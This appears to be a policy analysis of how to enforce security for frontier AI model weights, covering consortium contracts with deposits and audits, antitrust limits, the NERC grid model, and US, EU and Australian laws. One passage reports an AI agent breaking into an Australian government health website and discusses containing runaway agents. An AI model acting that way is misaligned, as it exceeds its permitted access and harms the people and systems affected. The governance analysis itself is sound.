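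Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, might object to a chip supplier enforcing a security standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he thinks the biggest threat to AI competition lies in the supply of chips, power and construction, and worries that a monopoly in one of these could squeeze the developers that depend on it. A developer could make that complaint if a dominant chip supplier refused to sell to it on security grounds.

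Large customers can switch between developers more easily than developers can switch clouds. A bank could refuse to buy from a company without a security certificate, and some customers have a reason to look at their contracts anyway. *United States*, a guide to new AI safety laws by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their agreements with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties. But customers mainly want the developer to protect their own data. If a foreign government copies the weights and leaves the bank's records alone, the bank has lost nothing. Each customer also accounts for a small share of the developer's sales. A hypothetical bank that spends $20 million a year with a developer whose revenue is $20 billion accounts for 0.1 per cent, so it would need many others to make the same demand.

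Government buyers already write security into contracts. A standard clause in American defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect certain defence information and report cyber incidents. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for federal agencies and can suspend a provider that no longer meets its requirements. Companies that break these terms can lose business. Governments also have a reason to enforce such terms, because they suffer some of the harm if another state steals a powerful model.

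Neither term clearly protects model weights. The defence clause covers the government's information, which would not normally include a developer's weights. FedRAMP checks the cloud service through which agencies use a model. Mitch and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore supply models to agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments, where thieves might find the same weights. An agency could close this gap with a new clause, but it would have to be willing to give up the model if the developer refused. When FedRAMP was slow to authorise new cloud providers, some agencies used uncertified services.

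Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. They already ask applicants for cyber insurance about safeguards such as multifactor authentication, and they can contest a claim if the answers were false. But an insurer cares about losses it may have to pay for. A theft that nobody notices leads to no claim, and harm to the public costs the insurer money only if the developer is legally liable and the policy covers it. There have also been too few thefts of frontier models to set a reliable price. A rich developer could go without insurance or buy it from a more lenient insurer.

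Government buyers look like the best of these candidates because they have fewer financial ties to the developers and already know how to enforce such terms. Cloud providers could do more damage to a developer that broke the rules, but they have stronger reasons not to.

### Why stolen weights are harder to punish

Investigators can trace card fraud to the shop that lost the data. A thief who copies model weights, however, leaves the originals in place and can run the copy on private computers. An intelligence agency that stole weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

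Weights are easy to trace if they become public. Each trained model has its own set of numbers, so the developer could confirm within hours that a leaked file was its own. This would catch a disgruntled employee who posted the file online, but not the most capable attackers, whom the higher security levels are meant to stop.

Banks can also calculate what card fraud costs them by adding up the refunds and the cost of new cards. Nobody could do the same for a stolen model. Its training cost measures what the thief saved, but the harm to the public depends on what the thief does with the model, perhaps years later. Most of the people harmed would be outsiders with no contract to enforce.

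A contract can't safely set damages for a theft without a reasonable estimate of the loss. A consortium would do better to charge members for missing safeguards, as Mastercard does when a merchant fails to comply, than to wait for a theft it may never hear about.

### When it pays to skip a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer *C* a year, after subtracting what the developer gains from better security. A developer that skips it has a probability *p* of getting caught and then paying a penalty *F*. Skipping saves *C* and costs *p* × *F* on average, so a developer that cares only about money will skip the safeguard unless *p* × *F* is greater than *C*.

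All the figures in this example are invented. The safeguard costs $40 million a year. Without it, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone steals the weights. If that happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone notices. If the consortium punishes only thefts that are noticed, *p* is 2 per cent, and the penalty must exceed $2 billion. If auditors look for the safeguard itself and catch half the members that lack it, a penalty of just over $80 million is enough.

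A member can avoid even the smaller penalty by resigning, so the consortium can take away only the value of membership, *V*, and any deposit it already holds, *D*. The developer will comply only if *p* × (*D* + *V*) is greater than *C*. Suppose membership is worth $50 million a year because some customers prefer certified developers. The table shows the developer's average gain for the year, in millions of dollars, if expulsion costs it that year's benefit.

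| Choice | No deposit | $50 million deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Join and install the safeguard | 10 | 10 |
| Join and skip the safeguard | 25 | 0 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Without a deposit, the developer does best by joining and cheating. It saves the cost of the safeguard and keeps the $50 million benefit half the time, for an average of $25 million. With a $50 million deposit, it also loses the deposit half the time, which reduces its average gain to zero. Any deposit above $30 million would make cheating less profitable than complying.

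The deposit doesn't give developers a reason to join, though. If membership were worth only $30 million, a developer that joined and complied would lose $10 million a year whatever the size of the deposit, so it would stay out. The benefit of membership has to come from outsiders, such as a government department that buys only from certified developers.

*C* is the hardest number to estimate. Buying equipment may be cheap for a frontier developer compared with slowing down its researchers, and the experts RAND consulted could not agree on how much trouble some safeguards would cause. If a safeguard delayed a new model by a month, a $50 million deposit might be far too small.

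### RAND's design for an industry certifier

Mitch and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed plan for a consortium of this kind. They compared American security regimes, giving the number as seven but listing eight: PCI DSS, the CIP standards, and rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, health records, cloud services and two kinds of government contractor. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mostly between January and March 2025.

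The interviews provide little evidence about whether a private contract would work. Mitch and colleagues conducted them mainly to learn which safeguards developers found difficult and how the government could help. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI laboratories, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

The study proposes four ways to improve security at frontier developers:

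- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A regulator in the Commerce Department could inspect them, fine them and halt training.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers would need a security authorisation before agencies could use their models. An extension of FedRAMP would check them and could withdraw the authorisation.
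- **Industry-led certification.** A consortium would write a standard and certify the developers that met it.
- **Voluntary collaboration.** The government would share intelligence, help test developers' defences and vet their staff, without imposing a common standard.

Mitch and colleagues rated each option on three scales. A high rating in the last column means the option puts little burden on industry.

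| Option | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Avoids burdening industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The industry body in the third option is called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Developers could choose whether to join, but members would have to accept its decisions. One committee would write the requirements, a second would certify developers, and a third would approve auditors. A neutral panel would hear disputes. Developers, security experts and non-voting government representatives would sit on the committees.

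A developer would register its model with FASSO and assess its own security. An outside auditor would then check it, and the certification committee would decide whether it passed. FASSO would publish the result in a register and keep monitoring the developer, which would have to report security incidents and major changes to the model. A developer that fell short would get a deadline to fix the problem. If it missed the deadline, FASSO could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violations.

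FASSO would have no fines and no deposit, so its power would depend on how much its certificate was worth. This is the main reason for the medium-low ratings. Mitch and colleagues also expect the consortium to keep its requirements fairly lenient so that developers would join. However, developers know which safeguards work on their own systems, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. FASSO could also examine each developer closely because there are only a few at the frontier, whereas the card brands could not do this with millions of shops.

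The ratings are the researchers' judgements, because public data could not show which regimes give the best security. Mitch and colleagues are also not entirely consistent about burden. They give industry certification the best burden rating in the summary but call its burden moderate in a later chapter.

One of their reasons for pessimism is doubtful, namely that both NERC and PCI DSS depend on government-authorised powers that the AI industry lacks. This has been true of NERC since 2005, but the card brands needed only ordinary contract law, and they were charging banks for violations years before any state mentioned PCI DSS in a statute. Nobody yet needs FASSO's certificate the way merchants needed the card networks, but a large buyer could change that without a new law.

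### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who agree on a standard have to consider antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering possible benefits, but they usually weigh the benefits of a joint standard against its harm to competition. A 2004 law confirms this approach for standards organisations that follow fair procedures, and can spare them the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs normally seek. It does not protect the companies that take part.

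Three Supreme Court cases show how setting an industry standard can lead to antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The court held that they could be liable. A security standard would carry a similar risk if large developers wrote it around equipment that only they could afford.

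*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a shop without a hearing. The court said the expulsion was not automatically illegal. For a court to condemn it without a full inquiry, the shop would have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. So a consortium can probably expel a member for poor security while membership is merely useful. As membership becomes essential, the contract gains its force, but the legal risk of expelling a member also grows.

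The riskiest step would be a joint refusal to supply. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its gas burner, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The court let the case go ahead. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google agreed to deny computing power to developers without a certificate, a developer they turned away could bring a similar complaint. The legal risk would be lower if a cloud provider made the decision alone, for its own reasons. It would also be lower for a fine that a member had agreed to in advance, if the consortium applied it evenly.

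The public argument in 2026 was mostly about agreements to slow AI development. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend than a security standard because it directly limits what customers can buy.

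OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

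Talking in public about coordination was still risky. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It is only a complaint, but it shows how plaintiffs could use a developer's cautious questions against that developer.

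Ferguson objected to the waiver on other grounds. On 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks these companies want barriers that protect them from new rivals. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without one.

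Accounts also differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei called his waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Lawyers were still debating in November whether such safety cooperation needs special protection, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

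A consortium that only wrote and audited a security standard could probably do without a waiver. It could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits. Security requirements may also be hard to separate from limits on pace, because strict safeguards can delay a model. The contract should therefore leave release dates and training schedules to each company, even if some members then comply without slowing down at all.

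### A minimum contract

A workable contract could be short. Each developer would sign with an independent non-profit organisation and promise to protect the weights of its most capable models with listed safeguards that an auditor can check. RAND's measures for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, would be a reasonable start. The contract could not require SL5 yet, because a standard that nobody can meet would lead only to false certificates or no members.

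Each member would pay a deposit into an account that the organisation controls. A flat $50 million would be trivial for Google and could ruin a small developer, so the deposit should grow with the member's revenue. The member would earn the interest. If it failed an audit and missed the deadline to fix the problems, it would lose part of the deposit, and then more each month. The forfeited money should go to something neutral, such as public security research, because rivals who shared it would profit from finding faults in each other. The contract would have to explain how the organisation calculated each charge, or a court might treat the charge as an unenforceable penalty.

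The organisation would choose the auditor and pay it from members' fees, so that a developer could not seek out a lenient one, as online shops can for their security scans. Auditors would arrive at short notice, examine the computers that hold the weights, and try to copy a harmless test file past the defences. The organisation would rotate auditors every few years so that none came to depend on one client.

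A member that still refused to make repairs would face expulsion, after written notice and a hearing before people who don't work for its rivals. The notice and hearing are fair to the member, and they would also help the organisation if the member sued. The organisation would publish the company's name, the date and the level it had failed to meet, but would withhold technical details that might help a thief.

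The contract also needs a rule about resignation, because otherwise a member that expected to fail an audit could leave the day before and take its deposit. A departing member should have to give a year's public notice and pass a final audit before getting its deposit back. Members could still leave, but customers and governments would have a year to ask why.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a thief can still target the least protected developer. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination, and Chinese developers would have little reason to pay deposits to an American organisation. Expelling a careless member would also end the audits that might have improved its security.

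Amodei himself made this objection on 30 November, arguing in a second essay on slowing AI development that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but start-ups can't. A private contract partly avoids that problem because start-ups can decline to sign, but a careless frontier developer can decline too.

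A contract among a few willing companies could still do some good. Models differ in ability, so a thief limited to unprotected models may get a weaker one. The members would also learn which safeguards an auditor can test and what they cost, which nobody outside the companies now knows. But the benefit shrinks as the best unprotected model catches up, which the consortium could not prevent.

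## Could a government make a developer consortium's security standard mandatory?

In 2024, AI policy fellow Christopher Covino proposed that Congress let the AI industry write its own standards, with a federal agency approving and overseeing them as FERC does for NERC's grid standards. He made the proposal in an opinion piece published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that originally would have let a new state office write and enforce rules for AI developers. Developers' existing voluntary safety and security commitments could become the first rules, and the Frontier Model Forum could grow into the body that writes and enforces them.

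His main argument was that Republicans and industry lobbyists would block a federal version of SB 1047, whereas a bill for a self-regulating cybersecurity body for water utilities had Republican sponsors and the industry's support. He thought AI developers would prefer no law at all but might come to accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. He conceded that the comparison may be optimistic, because water utilities have far less influence over Congress than large technology companies do.

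Covino also expected safety advocates to worry about lax standards and an industry that polices itself. He wanted them to push for a technically competent agency, which Congress would have to create or choose, to oversee the body, and for a way for civil society to take part. He did not think anyone was ready for such a system yet, and noted that the grid's system had developed over decades.

### The grid in 2005 and frontier AI in 2026

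Five conditions helped Congress to turn NERC's rules into law. Frontier AI meets some of them only in part.

| Condition | The grid in August 2005 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested rulebook | 90 measurable standards, based on decades of practice | Lists of safeguards and a draft for SL5, with little experience of auditing them |
| Competent overseer | FERC, an established regulator | A federal testing centre with no power to set binding rules |
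| Triggering event | A blackout that affected 50 million people | Break-ins by AI agents, but no public disaster |
| Shared risk among firms | One company's failure could black out its neighbours | A theft from one developer mostly harms outsiders |
| Industry support | One text that most trade groups backed | Competing proposals, and Meta's opposition to joint standards |

The rulebook may be the easiest gap to close. A few years under a private contract could give a consortium some of the experience that NERC had with its own rules. Contracts might therefore be most useful as a trial run for a statutory mandate.

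The obvious overseer is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, estimates that a House draft bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for it. She thinks this would not be enough for expert staff, whom the developers can pay more, or for secure computers for classified work. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a bill that would authorise CAISI to develop guidance and standards, but companies would not have to follow them. By contrast, FERC could already give orders to much of the electricity industry in 2005.

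Developers share the risk that a scandal at one of them will bring new rules for all. This gives them a weaker reason to want common standards than utilities had in 2005, because the rules may never come and a developer might prefer to lobby against them.

AI companies broadly support federal legislation but disagree about its terms. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to stop a release, which OpenAI opposes. The electricity industry, by contrast, had settled its main disagreements in a single text by 1999, six years before Congress used that text.

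### Could break-ins by AI agents serve as the trigger?

The Australian government has already gone at least part of the way. In 2026, an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November, the government released the recommendations of its review of the incident and announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. A parliamentary committee had recommended similar protections in October, so the review was probably not the only reason for the announcement.

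The response in the United States has so far been political pressure but no law. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. In a November NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress took almost two years to act after the 2003 blackout, so a few months of delay are little evidence that it won't act this time. But voters lost power in the blackout, while most people would know of an agent's break-in only from the news.

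The incidents also raise a different problem for lawmakers. In a weight theft, someone gets into the developer's computers and copies the model, whereas in these incidents a model running on the developer's computers got into someone else's. A developer can hinder both thieves and runaway agents by isolating its most sensitive machines, recording what they send and capping how fast data can leave. But vetting staff and guarding the building do nothing to stop an agent that already has permission to run on the developer's computers.

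Lawmakers who react to the agents may therefore write rules on containment and reporting but overlook theft. The Australian review's 18 recommendations included considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, when models act against their developers' intentions or agents cause cyber incidents.

Section 215 covered the grid's cybersecurity even though the 2003 blackout that prompted it was not an attack. A plan that already covers the security of model weights could likewise become law after an incident of another kind. ARI's plan does not clearly cover weight security, because theft of weights is not among the five kinds of risk it would require developers to address, which include biological weapons and loss of control.

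### What existing laws do with developers' own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to write their own security rules and follow them. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft.

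*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Verification is limited under SB 53, which does not require an outside audit. The state relies mainly on incident reports, the developers' own risk summaries and whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

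A consortium could use California's SB 53 to give its standard some legal force without a new law. Developers have to explain how their frameworks incorporate industry-consensus best practices, and the state can penalize a developer that does not comply with its own framework. If five developers agreed on a standard and copied it into their frameworks, the state could enforce it against all five.

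But this would be a weak version of the statutory route. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a safeguard it found inconvenient. The penalty is also small. If a safeguard cost $40 million a year, as in the invented contract example, the state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations a year to make skipping it unprofitable.

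New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also leaves the developer to write the security rule. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi notes that SB 53 inspired a similar framework in Illinois, where SB 315 also has developers publish their own frameworks. ARI objects that none of these state laws guarantees an adequate framework, which means a developer can promise little and still comply.

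SB 813, another California bill, came closer to Covino's idea. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would have written its own rules and checked compliance. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, and would have lost it by breaking the rules. Washington state had offered large merchants similar legal protection for complying with PCI DSS. The legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025.

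The European Union has the strongest penalties. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the computers they run on. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet this duty. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and civil society. Developers that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is roughly what RAND calls SL3.

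Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duty in the Act applies whether or not a developer signs. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Among rules for securing model weights, the code is the closest to a NERC standard, because a public authority has accepted a detailed text and can impose large fines for breaking the underlying duty. But developers could only comment on the drafts, not vote on them as industry does with NERC standards.

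### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Under it, Congress would apply the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationwide and override (preempt) state laws on the same risks. One clause would require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. The clause sets no required level of protection, so somebody would still have to write the standard.

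Under the blueprint, an outside auditor would check each large developer every year, and CAISI would test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the testing requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could finish ten tests on time and developers submitted fourteen models, developers could release four of them untested.

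Khan also thinks Congress might preempt the state laws before the federal methods and auditors exist, leaving no working rules. Even definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan sees no obvious need for a new industry of private auditors when the government could do the checking itself.

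Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors later split it up. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

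The sponsors put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, with heavier duties for larger developers.

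Under the bill, the government would license competing private verifiers to judge whether a developer had adequately reduced the risk of catastrophe. Each verifier could develop its own methods. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, likes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. But competition did not make the card industry's scanning services strict, and the government could revoke a licence only after discovering the bad work. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

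The bill's future depends on a new Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text.

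Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again. Frank Pallone will probably become chairman of the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Industry groups still want a single national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed suspending state powers even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

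Australia's plan is more explicit about security. Frontier developers operating there would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. They would also have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the country's AI Safety Institute. As of 11 November, the government had promised "significant penalties" but had not published a draft law. It also had not decided how large the penalties would be, which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

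None of these measures would let an agency approve a developer consortium's security standard and make it mandatory, as section 215 did for NERC's standards. The American proposals and state laws mostly leave each developer to write its own security plan, while Europe and Australia give the industry at most an advisory role. Congress would need a different bill to make a consortium's standard binding in this way.

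### Faster grid connection in return for security

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has suggested a way to bind data centres without waiting for such a bill. Many planned data centres face long waits for a grid connection. IFP (2026) proposed in the spring that FERC offer faster connections to those that agree to cut their power use when electricity is short and to meet strict security rules.

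Among other things, a data centre in the fast lane would separate its control systems from its AI computers, limit suppliers' remote access, guard its substation and report incidents that could affect its demand for power. An outside assessor would check it before connection and at intervals afterwards. Meanwhile, FERC would order NERC to write permanent CIP standards for large computing sites.

The fast lane could be worth more to a data centre's owner than the cost of the security needed to qualify for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new site would earn a profit of $2 million a day and the fast lane would connect it six months earlier. The owner would gain about $365 million, so it would be willing to spend $50 million on security to qualify. A consortium of developers has nothing comparable to offer its members. But the utility would lose most of its leverage once the site was running,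 unless it could reduce or cut off the site's power after a failed check.

The idea also has a firmer legal basis than most, because Section 215 covers "users" of the bulk-power system, and a large data centre is one. But FERC's authority extends only to the reliability of the grid. IFP's main worry is that a hacker could switch thousands of processors off and on together, making demand jump by gigawatts in a fraction of a second, so the rules it proposes would protect the systems that control the site's power. Stealing a copy of the model weights from another part of the building would not affect the grid, so FERC would have little basis for making rules to prevent it.

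Even the grid-related rules have been slow. NERC's drafting team left security out of its first round of standards for data centres, and one commenter suggested leaving it for a second round. In the spring, IFP thought binding duties on these sites were unlikely to take effect before 2028.

### How much power can a private body have?

A private body can help to regulate its industry if a government agency has the real authority, but Congress could not simply order every frontier developer to obey a consortium's rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for every mine. The court objected to giving private parties power over others in the same trade whose interests might conflict with theirs. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld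 a new coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them.

FERC's review keeps NERC within this limit. A reliability standard has no legal force until FERC finds that it is in the public interest, and FERC can change or cancel NERC's penalties. A private contract avoids the problem because the companies it binds have agreed to it.

A court may strike down a law that makes private rules binding if the government's review of those rules is too narrow, as happened in horse racing. In 2020, Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve the rules, but it could check only whether they were consistent with the law, not whether they were good policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022.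 Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, and in 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking part of the law. It rejected the enforcement part because the Authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say.

Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In June 2025, the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision and one of the other two, and told both courts to reconsider. The Court had just upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company did much of the work but a federal agency made the decisions. Neither of the two set-aside decisions is now a firm precedent, but their reasoning shows what a challenger would attack.

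The FINRA case began when FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, could review the decision. In November 2024, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC completed its review. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

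These cases suggest that if Congress creates an AI standards body, a government agency should be able to reject the body's rules as bad policy. Ideally, the agency could also amend them, which FERC cannot do with NERC's standards. The agency should also review any decision that would keep a developer out of the market before that decision takes effect. Hassabis's proposal would need this review in its later stage, when a model that failed its tests could not be sold in the United States. NERC's procedure is a reasonable model for ordinary fines, although its penalties can take effect while FERC is still reviewing them, and the Fifth Circuit's reasoning on horse racing might cast some doubt on that arrangement.

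Under these safeguards, the body would have to wait for an agency's approval and could not stop a dangerous release on its own, so the agency would need emergency powers.

### Who would supply the secret information?

A standard meant to protect against the most capable states has to reflect how they break into computers, and much of that knowledge is classified. Mitch and colleagues think the government should share more of it with developers even without a mandatory standard.

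Before classified intelligence could inform a mandatory standard, intelligence agencies would have to pass it to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and CAISI's staff would need security clearances. Khan writes that no usable arrangements for this exist, and she thinks distributing the intelligence may be much harder than collecting it.

NERC's way of writing standards makes it especially hard to keep secrets. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state can get into a common type of server through its maintenance port. A rule requiring companies to disconnect the port would be easy to write, but the members would have to vote on it and would want to know why they should pay for the change. An explanation good enough to persuade hundreds of voters would probably reach the foreign state too.

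Because there are few frontier developers, the government could give clearances to one or two security chiefs at each company and brief them in person, which would be impossible for the more than 1,800 companies on NERC's register. The security chiefs could then agree on a requirement whose text did not reveal the reason for it. But a start-up without cleared staff would have to accept the rule without knowing that reason, and might suspect that its larger rivals had written it to keep out competition.

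### How fast could the rules change?

NERC's standard on physical attacks took about 19 months to go from FERC's order to the first compliance date, and its standard on monitoring inside networks will take 68. IFP puts the doubling time of AI's abilities in cyberattacks at about five months. At that rate, they would grow roughly 14-fold in 19 months and more than 12,000-fold in 68, though extrapolating that far is too unreliable to serve as a forecast for 2028. Even if the growth slows sharply, attackers could have much better tools by the time a rule takes effect.

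Some security rules stay useful even as models change quickly. Two-person approval for copying weights, for example, is as sensible for next year's model as for this year's. Rules that depend on what an attacker can do, such as deadlines for installing security updates, are the most likely to become outdated. If AI can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack overnight, a 35-day limit, like the one some CIP requirements set for reviewing updates, is much too long.

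ARI would solve this by having the government write the rules. Developers would contribute expertise, but a regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could never lower the level of safety the standards provide. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt the development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

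An overseer with the power to write rules could correct a weak standard itself, which FERC cannot do. That power would do less to reduce delay. Even if FERC had written the network monitoring standard in a day, companies would still have had more than three years to install the equipment.

A government agency would also need time to write the standard. Khan points out that federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for their decision. This takes at least several months, but it makes it harder for the industry to shape the rules in private.

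The installation period may be easier to shorten for AI, because frontier developers have newer equipment than most utilities and far fewer sites. A law could give them 90 days for changes to software and access rights, and allow longer only for construction. In emergencies, the government could act faster. Since 2015, the energy secretary has been able to order protective measures for up to 15 days at a time, without waiting for a NERC standard, if the president declares a grid security emergency. A similar power for AI could let the government make developers disconnect a vulnerable system the same day.

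No emergency order can produce the specially constructed buildings in the SL5 draft, though. An overseer that wanted protection against the most capable states by 2030 would have to decide soon what developers should build, before knowing what models or attackers would be like then.
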